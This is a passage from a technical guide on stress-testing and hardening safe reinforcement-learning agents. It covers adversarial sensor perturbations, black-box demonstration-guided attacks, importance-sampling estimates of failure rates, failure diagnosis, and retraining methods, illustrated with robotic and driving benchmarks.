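Suppose one false reading makes a car clip a kerb, at a cost of 1, and another sends it down a faster road beside a wall. The critic gives the road a cost of 0 because an undisturbed car would detect the wall and stay clear of it, so the search picks the kerb. But a second false reading on that road could hide the wall and lead to a cost of 10, which the exact adversary would take into account. A maximum-reward search may reach that cost by luck, because it chooses the faster road and then the short cut close to the wall.

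Liu and colleagues prove in their appendix that the exact adversary exists, but in a later proof they treat the quick search as if it were that adversary. That step would need a critic trained on the disturbed agent.

Liu and colleagues suggest that whichever critic is more accurate gives the stronger adversary. PPO doesn't normally train critics that rate individual actions, so they had to add them. When they combined the two objectives with different weights, no weighting was clearly best.

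One remedy is a critic that expects further errors. Xu and colleagues define it by

$$\underline{Q}_c(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[c(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'\in\Omega(s')} \underline{Q}_c(s',a')\Big],$$

where $\Omega(s')$ contains every action that a permitted error could trigger in the next state $s'$. In the example above, this critic would give the road beside the wall a high cost. Xu and colleagues built an adversary on this critic, but it also tried to lower the reward and had a different error limit, so its mixed results say little about the critic itself. It raised the cost to 242 on one task, where the ordinary maximum-cost search reached 11, but on Car-Run it reached only 31, compared with 282.

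The other remedy is to train the adversary. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) shows that, for a fixed agent, choosing false observations is a Markov decision process. Any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can therefore train the adversary, though it may not find the best one. The paper's adversary minimises the agent's reward, but a tester can train one to maximise the safety cost instead.

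### An attack that needs only demonstrations

All of these adversaries except random errors use the tested agent's own networks. Fan and colleagues asked what an adversary could do without access to those networks. For each agent, they used 20 recorded runs of safe behaviour and a copy of the task environment, including its reward. As described earlier, they trained a learner in this environment and inferred a constraint from the differences between its states and the recorded ones. They then used the learner as a stand-in for the tested agent. They also trained a model to predict the next observation from the current one and an action.

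At each step, their adversary looks for the error $\delta$ that solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \hat{c}\big(f(o_t,\ \hat{\pi}(o_t+\delta))\big),$$

where $o_t$ is the true observation, $\hat{\pi}$ is the stand-in policy, $f$ predicts the next observation and $\hat{c}$ scores how unsafe it looks. The model $f$ gets the true observation because an error changes the agent's action and not the robot's position. The adversary improves the error in 25 gradient steps and then passes it to the real agent, without trying out any candidates on that agent first. It still needs to read and alter the agent's observations as the run proceeds.

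Fan and colleagues tested four agents that Liu and colleagues had released and one agent on a driving task, with three error limits for each. In 12 of the 15 conditions, the attack caused more cost than two kinds of random error, the only other methods with equal access. Random error is easy to beat, so it is more impressive that in 7 of those 12 conditions the attack also beat the maximum-cost and maximum-reward adversaries, which could use the agents' critics.

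On the driving task, the largest errors raised the average cost from 0.01 to 11.9, while the reward fell only from 257 to 247. On Drone-Run, the reward rose from 829 to 964 as the errors grew, but it was still below the 1,137 that the undisturbed drone earned, so a monitor could have detected the difference.

#### Which part of the attack matters

To test the learned constraint, Fan and colleagues replaced it with versions trained on shuffled labels. Both versions used the real agent's gradients, so neither needed the stand-in policy. The table shows average costs at an error limit of 0.10. It also includes the full attack, whose results come from 50 runs instead of 20.

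| Method | Car-Circle | Car-Run | Drone-Circle | Drone-Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Random errors | 39.1 | 34.0 | 11.7 | 128.8 |
| Shuffled constraint, real agent's gradients | 52.8 | 49.8 | 14.9 | 83.9 |
| Learned constraint, real agent's gradients | 100.7 | 70.2 | 68.8 | 267.1 |
| Learned constraint, stand-in policy | 96.8 | 58.5 | 43.2 | 65.6 |

The learned constraint clearly helps on every task, but on Drone-Run the full attack did only about half as well as random errors. The same constraint reached 267 with the real agent's gradients, so the stand-in policy probably caused the poor result.

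The demonstrations don't have to come from the tested agent. Across 11 pairs of separately trained agents, demonstrations from the other agent in the pair worked about as well as the tested agent's own. They beat random errors in 25 of 33 conditions, compared with 19 for the agent's own. That 19 of 33 is a much lower success rate than the 12 of 15 in the main result, which is a reason for caution about the main result. Fan and colleagues didn't test whether demonstrations transfer between tasks or between robots that move differently.

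#### Hardened agents

Liu and colleagues had also released agents trained to resist false observations. Some had acted on false observations during training, while others had trained with a smoothness penalty for behaving differently when an observation was false. Fan and colleagues attacked one agent of each kind per task, again with a limit of 0.10.

| Training | Car-Circle | Drone-Circle | Drone-Run |
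|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.8 | 43.2 | 65.6 |
| Maximum-reward errors | 66.6 | 29.1 | 210.3 |
| Maximum-cost errors | 65.1 | 43.2 | 108.2 |
| Random errors | 71.9 | 46.7 | 259.2 |
| Smoothness penalty, action-difference errors | 56.1 | 15.3 | 28.6 |
| Smoothness penalty, maximum-cost errors | 0.8 | 9.9 | 0.0 |
| Smoothness penalty, maximum-reward errors | 31.3 | 13.8 | excluded: agent failed the task |

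Having agents act on false observations during training protected them inconsistently, but the test allowed errors two to four times as large as Liu and colleagues' training did. The high safety costs on Drone-Run don't show that this training made the drone less safe, because the attack on the drone trained without it was unusually weak.

The smoothness penalty with maximum-cost errors gave the best results, but these also need caution. On Car-Circle, the cost was 0.8 when the attack used the stand-in policy but 7.5 when it used the agent's own gradients. Liu and colleagues' maximum-cost adversary had caused an average cost of 91 in five Car-Circle agents trained the same way, even though its errors were half as large. Fan and colleagues tested a single agent, which may have been unusually robust, or their attack may have missed its weakness.

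Altering the demonstrations before release didn't reliably protect the agent either. On Drone-Run, the effect of adding noise or random behaviour to them ranged from an 84% reduction in the attack's cost to a 25-fold increase. A wider safety margin worked better on Car-Run. Agents trained with a different algorithm drove more slowly and had no violations at limits up to 0.10, but earned 7% to 15% less reward.

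#### A physical robot

Fan and colleagues also attacked a small wheeled robot on an indoor track. Its software turned each camera image and two motion readings into 130 numbers, and the adversary changed those numbers by up to 0.1. The robot left the track in 17 of 19 attacked runs, but in none of the 5 runs with random errors or the 20 without errors. Two action-difference methods that used the same stand-in policy made it leave the track in 10 of 25 runs.

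A maximum-cost search that used the robot's own critic succeeded in only 3 of 10 runs. Fan and colleagues found that this critic was nearly flat and mostly led the search to reduce the throttle. The critic also rated states instead of actions. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* explains that such critics are poor guides because they rate the false state as if the robot were really there, while the robot acts in the true one. Fan and colleagues tested one trained policy on one robot, and they didn't show that anyone could produce the required errors by placing something in front of the camera.

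### Testing one's own agent

A developer has the agent's critics and gradients, so they can run the quick maximum-cost and maximum-reward searches first. Random and action-difference errors are also worth testing, since each beat a more elaborate method on at least one task. The critics should only guide the search. The developer needs the true safety cost to compare the results, recorded separately from the reward and from early endings.

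Repeating the test with several error limits helps check the search itself. An adversary allowed large errors can still choose small ones, so the exact maximum cost never falls as the limit rises. If the measured cost falls, the search has missed a stronger attack. In Zhu and colleagues' tests with two or three deceived agents, both versions of their own attack were strongest at a limit of about 0.06 and weaker above it.

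If the quick searches find little, the next step is to train an adversary, which takes a lot of compute. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that running three kinds of trained adversary with many settings took about 1,382 CPU-hours for one training method in one environment.

A tester without access to an agent's networks can still use the demonstration-guided attack, given some recordings and a suitable simulator. A developer therefore can't rely on keeping the networks secret to protect the agent, especially if anyone has published recordings of another safe agent doing the same task.

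## Judge what a failure or a clean result shows

The commercial truck described earlier never crashed in 2,000 random rollouts, yet an adversary made it crash in nearly every run. These results are compatible because the random rollouts only limit how often the truck can plausibly fail under the assumed sensor errors. The adversary's runs prove that failures exist but can't be used to estimate how common they are.

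### What clean random rollouts support

If an agent fails with probability $p$ on each rollout, the chance that $n$ independent rollouts all pass is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives the largest failure probability that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After $n$ clean rollouts, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure probability is below about $3/n$. For the truck's 2,000 rollouts, that bound is 0.15%. An agent that failed more often than that would pass all 2,000 less than 5% of the time.

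The survey by Corso and colleagues gives a more general bound, based on Hoeffding's inequality. With 2,000 clean rollouts, it supports only a failure probability below about 3%, which is 20 times looser than $3/n$. The survey also describes a Bayesian method, which starts from a prior belief about the failure probability. If the prior treats every value as equally likely, the bound is again almost exactly $3/n$.

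The rule requires independent rollouts, disturbances at their natural rates and an agent that doesn't change. If engineers retrain the agent, the count starts again from zero.

Rare failures take many random rollouts to find. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained simulated humanoids to stand without falling, and a typical one fell once in 110,000 rollouts. Seeing at least one fall with 95% probability takes about 330,000 random rollouts, more than the researchers used to train the agent. After 110,000 rollouts, there is still a 37% chance of having seen no falls.

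Even then, one failure gives a poor estimate of the failure probability. With a single fall in 330,000 rollouts, the 95% confidence interval for that probability runs from about 1 in 13 million to 1 in 59,000.

### Why a clean adversarial search is different

An adversary chooses its disturbances, so its rollouts don't occur at natural rates and the $3/n$ rule doesn't apply. Even ten thousand clean tests in the wrong region put no bound on the failure probability elsewhere.

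One of Uesato and colleagues' adversaries replayed starting conditions that had caused failures during training. On a driving task, fewer than 20 of the racetracks that had caused failures could also occur in the test, and the trained agents handled all of them. But the same agents crashed once in every 200 to 2,700 random rollouts, because they had learned to drive those tracks but not every track.

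Testers sometimes report *coverage* instead of a probability. One measure in the survey by Corso and colleagues lays a grid with spacing $\delta$ over the space of disturbances and computes

$$C = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{\min(d_j, \delta)}{\delta},$$

where $n$ is now the number of grid points and $d_j$ is the distance from grid point $j$ to the nearest test. Coverage is 1 if there is a test at every grid point. With ten disturbances and ten values for each, that would take ten billion tests. Even full coverage can miss a failure region that fits between grid points.

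A more practical check is to run the same search on an earlier version of the agent that has known failures. If the search misses those failures, a clean result on the final agent is only weak evidence that the agent is safe.

### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind used earlier versions of the agent to guide the search. A failure predictor is hard to train on a humanoid that falls once in 110,000 rollouts, because there are almost no falls to learn from. But the same humanoid had fallen much more often earlier in training, and the researchers already had those recordings.

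They trained a neural network to predict the probability of failure from the starting condition, the stage of training and the amount of random exploration in the agent's actions. The starting condition was a pose for the humanoid and the shape of the track for the car. They left out the very beginning of training, when the agents failed constantly.

To find a failure in the final agent, the adversary drew 10,000 natural starting poses, or 1,000 tracks, and tested the agent only on the one with the highest predicted risk. If the agent passed, the adversary drew a new batch. The table gives the expected number of rollouts before the first failure, as the median over five agents with the range in brackets.

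| Task | Failure predictor | Random sampling | Replaying training failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 33 (19–56) | 110,000 (60,000–180,000) | 10,000 (9,000–220,000) |
| Driving | 5 (3–11) | 1,000 (200–2,700) | no advantage over random |

For the humanoid, the expected time fell from 77 hours to 6 minutes. Training the predictor took another 70 minutes, so the overall reduction was about 61-fold. On the driving task, it was 27-fold.

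The method assumes that weak and strong agents fail in similar ways. The predictor doesn't need accurate probabilities, since the adversary only uses it to rank starting conditions. Suppose early humanoids fall from a tenth of all crouched starting poses, and the final one falls from one in 10,000. A predictor trained on the early agents would overestimate the final agent's risk by a factor of 1,000, but it would still direct the search to crouched poses. But if the final agent has a new weakness in upright poses, which earlier versions handled well, the predictor will steer the search away from it.

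The predictor also helped choose between agents. The researchers compared 50 versions of the humanoid from different points in training. After 500,000 random rollouts in total, 36 versions had never failed, so random testing couldn't rank them. A method based on the predictor picked a version that was more than three times as reliable as the one random testing picked. The latest version was not always the safest, because reliability rose and fell during training.

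### Importance sampling

An adversary's failure rate is too high to use as an estimate, but a tester can correct it if the adversary draws disturbances at random with known probabilities. *Importance sampling* gives each rollout a weight equal to the natural probability of its disturbances, $p(x)$, divided by the adversary's probability of choosing them, $q(x)$:

$$\hat P_{\text{fail}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,\mathbb{1}[\text{rollout } i \text{ fails}].$$

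If the adversary picks a disturbance ten times as often as it naturally occurs, each resulting failure counts as a tenth of a failure. The weight divides by $q(x)$, which cancels the $q(x)$ in the sampling, so the estimate is right on average. This works only if the adversary has some chance of choosing every disturbance that can cause a failure.

Suppose 99% of starting conditions are easy and lead to failure with probability 0.00001, while 1% are hard and lead to failure with probability 0.01. The true failure probability is about 0.00011. Uesato and colleagues prove that the sampling distribution with the least variance is

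$$q^*(x) \propto p(x)\sqrt{f(x)},$$

where $f(x)$ is the probability of failure from start $x$. The square root appears because the outcome of a rollout from a given start is still partly random, and its standard deviation is about $\sqrt{f(x)}$ when failures are rare. Starts with more variable outcomes need more rollouts.

| | Easy starts | Hard starts |
|---|---|---|
| Natural share | 99% | 1% |
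| Share under the best sampling | 76% | 24% |
| Weight of each failure | 1.31 | 0.041 |
| Expected failures in 100,000 natural rollouts | 1 | 10 |
| Expected failures in 100,000 rollouts with the best sampling | 0.8 | 242 |

The best sampling therefore produces about 22 times as many failures. The weighted total is $242 \times 0.041 + 0.8 \times 1.31$, or about 11. Dividing this by 100,000 gives the correct probability of 0.00011.

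For the same accuracy, this method needs about 6.4 times fewer rollouts than random sampling. The saving is smaller than 22-fold because easy starts account for 9% of the risk and their failures are still rare.

#### When more failures make the estimate worse

Drawing hard starts 99.9% of the time produces about 91 times as many failures as random sampling, but the failure-rate estimate then needs about 89 times as many rollouts for the same accuracy. This is because each easy start now has a weight of 990, so the rare failures from easy starts dominate the variance.

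With 100,000 rollouts, only about 100 would begin from easy starts. Almost certainly none of those would fail, so the estimate would usually be 9% too low. About once in a thousand repeats, a rollout from an easy start would fail and the estimate would jump to roughly 90 times the true value. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem "under-coverage" and notes that an estimate can collapse even as the sampler finds more failures.

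Corso and colleagues point out that large weights are a warning sign. A common summary is the *effective sample size*, $(\sum w_i)^2 / \sum w_i^2$, where $w_i$ is the weight of rollout $i$. For 100,000 rollouts, it is about 77,000 with the best sampling and about 100 when 99.9% of starts are hard. However, it can't reveal a region that the adversary never visited, because there are no rollouts from that region whose large weights would lower it.

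A simple precaution is to draw some disturbances at their natural rates. He, Tian and colleagues (2026) do this when they select risky scenarios for robots in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*. If a tenth of the draws are natural, no weight can exceed 10. But when the adversary draws separately at every step, the weights multiply over the rollout and can still become very large. He, Tian and colleagues also caution that reweighting can't add scenarios missing from the data.

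#### Estimates for the humanoid and the car

Uesato and colleagues used their failure predictor in place of the unknown $f(x)$. Estimating the true failure probability to within a factor of three, with 95% confidence, then took 15,000 rollouts instead of 510,000 for the humanoid, and 750 instead of 11,000 for the car.

These savings of 34 and 14 times are much smaller than the savings in finding one failure, because an estimate has to account for all the important kinds of failure. They are also better evidence that weak and strong agents failed in similar ways, because a predictor that overlooked a common kind of failure would have produced bad estimates. The researchers checked the estimates against 20 million random humanoid rollouts and 5 million driving ones.

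If the predictor rates a dangerous start as nearly safe, the method will usually underestimate the failure probability. The researchers suggest also running random sampling and using its estimate if it finds at least several failures. At worst, this doubles the number of rollouts.

### Newer estimators

The 2018 method chooses only the starting conditions. SPAIS, introduced in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024), chooses a disturbance at every step based on the current state. It keeps a set of rollouts, proposes new ones, and tends to retain those that are both likely and close to failure. It then trains a neural network to produce disturbances like those in the retained rollouts and repeats the process.

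They tested it on four simulated systems with failure probabilities between 0.00002 and 0.00007. Each method used 50,000 rollouts per estimate. The table gives each method's average error over ten estimates, as a percentage of the reference value.

| System | Random sampling | Cross-entropy method | Reinforcement learning | SPAIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing pendulum | 81% | 53% | 47% | 6% |
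| Car at a pedestrian crossing | 28% | 22% | 41% | 9% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 54% | 26% | 91% | 18% |
| F-16 ground avoidance | 74% | 113% | 94% | 9% |

The reference values came from 10 million random rollouts, which contained only about 200 to 660 failures per system. These values are therefore uncertain by roughly 4% to 7%, so SPAIS was about as accurate on the pendulum as this test could measure.

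The pendulum can fall to the left or the right, but the cross-entropy method pushed it in only one direction. Its estimates varied very little between repeats, but they were all about half the true value, so their agreement did not show that they were accurate.

When each simulation takes a lot of compute, a tester can fit a surrogate model and use it to calculate the failure probability. In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023), Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues tested a neural network that finds the runway in camera images during landing. A failure was an image in which the network missed the runway. The angle of approach and the distance to the runway defined each test.

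In each round, the method ran three simulations: one where the surrogate was most uncertain, one on the predicted boundary between passing and failing, and one inside the predicted failure region. It found 571 failures in 999 simulations, where random sampling would have found about 6. The estimated failure probability was 0.0058, about a hundredth of the failure rate among the simulations the method ran.

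The estimate came from the surrogate's predictions on a grid of 250,000 points, so its accuracy depends on how well the surrogate predicts between the 999 real tests. It also depends on the assumed distribution of approach angles. Moss and colleagues acknowledge this and would like to replace the assumed distribution with flight data. A dense grid is practical for two variables but not for the long sequences of disturbances that SPAIS handles.

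Most of these estimators have no error guarantee for a limited number of rollouts, but *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes one with such a guarantee.

### Check each reported failure

Before anyone changes the agent, the tester should find out whether a reported failure is repeatable and what caused it. The tester should first replay the rollout with the same random seed to check the recording, then keep the disturbance and change the seed to see how often the failure recurs. Suppose an adversary tries 200 starts that each fail 1% of the time. It will probably find a failure, but that start will pass about 99 of the next 100 replays with new seeds. The failure is real, but a report should give its rate as 1% rather than imply that the start always fails.

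The search has to stop before these replays begin. Otherwise, it can keep choosing disturbances under which the agent did badly by chance, and the same luck that biased the search will bias the check. *Where World Models Break* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) follows this rule in looking for errors in world models, which are networks that predict the consequences of an agent's actions. On new seeds, 24 inputs chosen by the search had an average error score of 1.31, compared with 1.19 for the default starting position, so the weakness was repeatable but modest on average.

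They also tested the neighbours of each input by moving one setting to the next allowed value. The average error score was 1.252 around the eight worst inputs, 0.608 around middling inputs and 0.546 around random ones. A failure that persists under small changes is more likely to matter in practice than one that needs an exact combination of settings.

Warner and colleagues made a similar check on the truck. They moved the other vehicle's cut-in point 5 metres in either direction and ran the trained adversary without further training. The truck crashed in all 100 runs at each new point.

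#### A second measure of safety

A second safety measure can reveal mistakes in the first and show how a failure developed. For example, the braking calculation described earlier separated the truck's unavoidable crashes from its planner's faults. Warner and colleagues also recorded the time to collision, which fell below 1.5 seconds in ten runs that ended without a crash.

An apparent failure can also come from the tool used to measure it. Shi and colleagues used a small separate network to read positions from a world model's internal state. In one case, changing only the starting position raised the error in the predicted future position from 13.2 to 89.0 pixels. The small network's own error rose only from 1.13 to 1.66 pixels, too little to explain the larger increase.

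#### Shrink the disturbance

Adversaries often add disturbances that contribute nothing to the failure. A tester can remove them by setting half of the disturbances to zero and replaying the run. If the run still fails, that half wasn't necessary. Repeating this with smaller blocks might reduce 200 steps of wind to three gusts.

The tester can then make the remaining disturbances smaller. If a sensor error of 0.10 m causes a crash and 0.05 m doesn't, the next value to try is 0.075 m. This produces a simpler and usually more likely failure. A smaller error is occasionally worse than a larger one, so it is worth trying a few values below the apparent threshold.

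With many failures, it also helps to look for what they share. Warner and colleagues applied principal component analysis, which finds the main patterns of variation in a data set, to 300 of the truck's failures and found three groups. Errors along the road mattered more than sideways errors, and the moments just before impact had the most influence. Replaying typical error patterns reconstructed from the groups caused collisions again. But for errors along the road, the first three components explained only 40% of the variation, so these patterns leave out much of the detail.

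### From the simulator to the real system

A simulator may produce failures that don't happen in reality and miss some that do. Replaying only the simulated failures on the real system can reveal the false failures but not the missed ones, so the tester also needs to try some cases that passed in simulation. For the runway detector, Moss and colleagues suggest flying a representative selection of the simulated cases that are safe to fly and comparing the results.

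Real tests are usually too few to establish a low failure rate. By the $3/n$ rule, 30 clean runs on a robot support only the claim that it fails in fewer than about 10% of runs, so it makes sense to choose those runs carefully.

*Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (Parashar, Luo and colleagues, August 2026) presents a method for choosing test cases. It assumes that the tester can run many tests on a *proxy* but only a few on the *target*. A surrogate model trained on the target tests predicts how the target will perform. The method adjusts these predictions using the proxy's results, according to how closely the proxy and target have agreed on similar cases. It then selects cases that differ from those already tested and on which it predicts the target will fail.

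In theory, the proxy can reduce the variance of the predicted risk by at most a fraction $\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the proxy's correlation with the surrogate's predictions for the target. The maximum reduction is 25% for a correlation of 0.5 and about 2% for a correlation of 0.15.

The experiments fit this pattern. One pair used real driving images as the target and computer-generated copies as the proxy, with a correlation of about 0.5. For the same number of samples, 24% of the selected cases were failures with the proxy and 14% without it. Another pair used two ways of simulating a driving planner, with a correlation of about 0.15. In that pair, 32% of the selected cases were failures with the proxy and 35% without it, although the failures found with the proxy were slightly more varied.

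Parashar and colleagues report that their method found up to twice as many target failures as random sampling and other selection methods. But only one of the four systems they tested was a physical robot, a four-legged Unitree Go2. In two repeats of 30 tests each, about 60% of the tests chosen by their method were failures, compared with 50% for an earlier method. For the most severe failures, the figures were 20% and zero.

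### Find out what is at fault

The robot experiment also shows how easily a tester can misread a failure. The robot had to walk at a commanded velocity, and a large average difference between that and its actual velocity counted as a failure. It walked inside a square of cardboard boxes, and when the command was fast enough to take it past them, its obstacle avoidance switched on and it stopped.

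Those runs scored as failures, although the robot did the right thing by any ordinary standard of safety. The score measured how well the robot followed the speed command, and the test area was too small for some of the commands.

The comparison with the simulator was also flawed, because the simulated robot used a policy trained by reinforcement learning while the real one used the manufacturer's walking controller. The experiment can't show whether a difference between their results came from the simulator's physics, the boxes or the controller. To test whether failures transfer, the tester would have to run the same controller on both robots and add the boxes and the obstacle avoidance to the simulator.

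The following observations help to locate a fault in general.

| Observation | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| A person watching the rollout, or a second safety measure, finds nothing unsafe | the score |
| The failure disappears with shorter time steps or more realistic physics | the simulator |
| No controller could have avoided the failure | the adversary's limits |
| Another controller passes the same test, and the failure persists on new seeds and in a better simulator | the tested agent |

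None of these checks is conclusive alone. Two simulators can have the same error, and a second measure doesn't help if it relies on the same faulty position data. The human check matters most for a learned score, because an adversary exploits the score's errors.

The diagnosis determines what the engineers should change. For the four-legged robot, they should use a larger test area or a score that allows for emergency stops. Training the robot to do better on the existing score would reward it for walking into the boxes.

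## Retrain the agent on the failures found

If the checks show that the agent itself is at fault, engineers can use the failures to retrain it. The table lists three ways to do so.

| Method | What the engineers train | When it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Repair | the finished agent, on a growing set of failures | every known failure passes and a new search finds no others |
| Adversarial training | the agent, alongside an adversary that keeps adapting | usually after a set number of rounds |
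| Separate safety policy | a second policy that takes over near danger | in each run, it hands back control once the task policy's next action looks safe |

### Repair known failures

Engineers already used counterexample-guided repair on image classifiers and other supervised models when Boetius and Leue (2024), in *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics*, adapted it to agents. The loop has four steps:

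1. Search for starting states from which the agent reaches an unsafe state.
2. Retrain the agent until it is safe from all of them.
3. Search again and add any new failures to the set.
4. Stop if the agent is safe from every start in the set. Otherwise, go back to step 2.

The set keeps old failures because a change that fixes a new one can bring an old one back.

Step 2 is difficult because every change to the agent needs a new simulation to check it, and gradients calculated through a long rollout can become enormous. Boetius and Leue therefore use a *safety critic* $\tilde V$, which predicts the worst margin of the rollout from a given start. With $F$ as the set of known failures and $R$ as the task reward of a rollout, the retraining problem is

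$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[R] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \tilde V(s_0) \ge 0 \ \text{ for every } s_0 \in F.$$

The critic can be wrong too, so the algorithm first trains it to give a negative value to every start that still fails. It then retrains the agent, simulates those starts again, and repeats both steps until they all pass. Once the agent has changed, the critic's training no longer has to account for why the original agent failed, so the next update may restore the original agent and the cycle can repeat. Boetius and Leue suggest keeping the old unsafe rollouts in the critic's training data.

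If the repair loop searches with a complete verifier, which finds a failure whenever one exists, the agent is safe from every permitted start once the loop stops. With falsification, stopping shows only that the last search found no failures. The loop may also never stop, and Boetius and Leue had not yet tested their algorithm in experiments.

#### Change the policy only near the failure

*Counterexample Guided RL Policy Refinement Using Bayesian Optimization* (Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta, 2021) tests a repair method on four simulated tasks. The method uses Bayesian optimisation to search for failures over 200 simulations, avoiding regions where it has already found them. In each failed rollout, it finds the first unsafe state and trains a substitute policy from the states just before it. It then moves the original policy towards the substitute's actions on those rollouts, in small steps that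 leave the rest of the policy's behaviour much the same.

The researchers decided against letting the substitute override the original policy at those states, because the original policy would then never learn a more rewarding way around the danger.

The table compares the repaired agent with three agents that they trained from scratch with a penalty for violations. The numbers are failures found.

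| Task | Ordinary runs only | Failures only | Ordinary runs and failures | Repaired agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole on a cart | 179 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Swing up a pendulum | 89 | 102 | 0 | 89 |
| Two-legged walker | 45 | 145 | 41 | 0 |
| Land a spacecraft | 42 | 18 | 5 | 0 |

Training only on failures made the walker much worse, because it lost good behaviour that it would have learned from the ordinary runs. Repairing the walker took about 2.8 million steps, not counting the original agent's training, compared with 8 million for training from scratch on both kinds of run. The pendulum result is unclear, because Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta write that the repaired agents had no failures left, but their table lists 89, the same number as for the original agent.

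Mistakes in the score also carry over into retraining. In the paper's worked example, a lander below 5 m must keep its tilt above −0.5. The score is the sum of two margins, (height − 5) + (tilt + 0.5), and a negative total counts as a failure. A lander at 1 m with a tilt of −0.3 meets the requirement but scores −3.8, so engineers would retrain the agent to fix a safe landing. Dividing each margin by its range before adding still gives −0.2. Taking the larger margin instead, as the robustness rule for "or" does, gives the correct result of 0.2.

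### Train against an adversary throughout

Liu and colleagues used their maximum-cost and maximum-reward adversaries for training as well as testing. The agent solves the usual Lagrangian problem, but acts on false observations throughout:

$$\min_{\lambda\ge0}\ \max_\pi\ J_r(\pi\circ\nu) - \lambda\big(J_c(\pi\circ\nu)-d\big),$$

where $\nu$ is the adversary, $d$ the cost budget and $\lambda$ the multiplier. Each round has three steps:

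1. Run the agent on the adversary's false observations.
2. Use those runs to update the policy and the multiplier.
3. Retrain the adversary's critics for the new policy and raise the error limit $\epsilon$.

The error limit starts low because a strong adversary can stop an untrained agent from exploring. For example, a car that leaves the road whatever it does may learn only to stand still. Raising the limit gradually lets the agent learn the task before it faces a strong adversary.

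The table shows results before and after training against the maximum-cost adversary. The tests used the same error limits as the training. Cost is the number of unsafe steps per run.

| Task | Reward without errors | Cost, maximum-cost errors | Cost, maximum-reward errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 561 → 506 | 184.0 → 0.0 | 184.1 → 0.02 |
| Drone-Run | 346 → 263 | 79.0 → 3.0 | 78.8 → 13.5 |
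| Ant-Run | 703 → 615 | 65.6 → 2.2 | 120.7 → 5.3 |
| Car-Circle | 447 → 270 | 38.6 → 1.4 | 89.2 → 9.0 |
| Drone-Circle | 707 → 310 | 24.1 → 0.9 | 20.0 → 11.2 |
| Ant-Circle | 187 → 122 | 67.4 → 1.9 | 80.6 → 9.0 |

Training with random errors was no substitute. On Car-Run, it left the car unsafe for 184 of 200 steps under the maximum-cost adversary.

Retraining reduced task reward by 10% on Car-Run, 40% on Car-Circle and 56% on Drone-Circle. The retrained Car-Run agent earned 506 with accurate sensors but 553 under the maximum-cost adversary, still without violations. It had probably learned to drive slowly enough that a false reading could speed it up without pushing it over the speed limit. That caution is unnecessary if the real sensors never make errors as large as the adversary's, so engineers should base the error limit on their own sensors. Fan and colleagues also report that lower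 costs under attack came with lower reward without an attack on Drone-Run, 553 compared with 1,137.

Liu and colleagues warn that computing an attack at every step makes data collection compute-intensive, and that training may become unstable on more complex problems.

#### Errors linked over time

A faulty sensor often drifts instead of jumping about. TCRL, the method of Xu and colleagues, trains for errors of this kind. If $p_t$ is the error at step $t$, the adversary must satisfy

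$$\|p_t-p_{t-1}\| \le \bar\epsilon_t, \qquad \bar\epsilon_t = \bar\epsilon_{t-1}+\alpha\|p_{t-1}\|,$$

where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. The error can change only a little from one step to the next, but the permitted change grows as the run goes on.

TCRL applies the cost budget without training an adversary. It applies the budget to the critic described earlier, which assumes that every later observation may also be false. It also limits how strongly rewards at nearby steps correlate and how abruptly their distribution changes, to make them harder for an attacker to predict. The paper's formula for training the critic has a minimum where the critic's definition has a maximum, which matters to anyone implementing the method.

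The next table gives average costs for agents trained in different ways. The first four numeric columns are for linked errors, and the last two are for the ordinary maximum-cost adversary.

| Task | No robust training | Random errors | Maximum cost | TCRL | Maximum cost, ordinary attack | TCRL, ordinary attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle | 75.4 | 72.8 | 25.3 | 3.8 | 8.6 | 15.6 |
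| Ball-Run | 241.5 | 140.4 | 29.3 | 1.6 | 4.6 | 6.6 |
| Car-Circle | 2.7 | 38.4 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 7.6 |
| Car-Run | 30.8 | 34.5 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.72 |

Xu and colleagues highlight that TCRL reduces cost by up to 190.77 times. That figure compares a cost of 0.18 with one of 34.5 on Car-Run. The older maximum-cost training already got the cost down to 0.36 on that task, so TCRL improves on it by less than a fifth of an unsafe step per run. The gains on the two Ball tasks are much larger in absolute terms and more convincing. However, the older training was safer than TCRL on all four tasks under the ordinary maximum-cost adversary.

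TCRL lowered the undisturbed reward by 7% to 17%. The linked adversary was probably far from the strongest possible attack, which casts doubt on the test. It was supposed to lower reward as well as raise cost, but it raised the TCRL agent's reward on Car-Run from 760 to 900.

#### A falsifier as the adversary

An adversary trained by reinforcement learning needs a reward, which can be hard to design for a traffic rule that involves a sequence of events. *Falsification-Based Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Nair and Althoff, 2020) avoids hand-designing this reward by training the adversary to minimise temporal-logic robustness, the margin by which a rollout satisfies a requirement written in temporal logic. Someone still has to write the requirement, but the margin is then computed from it automatically.

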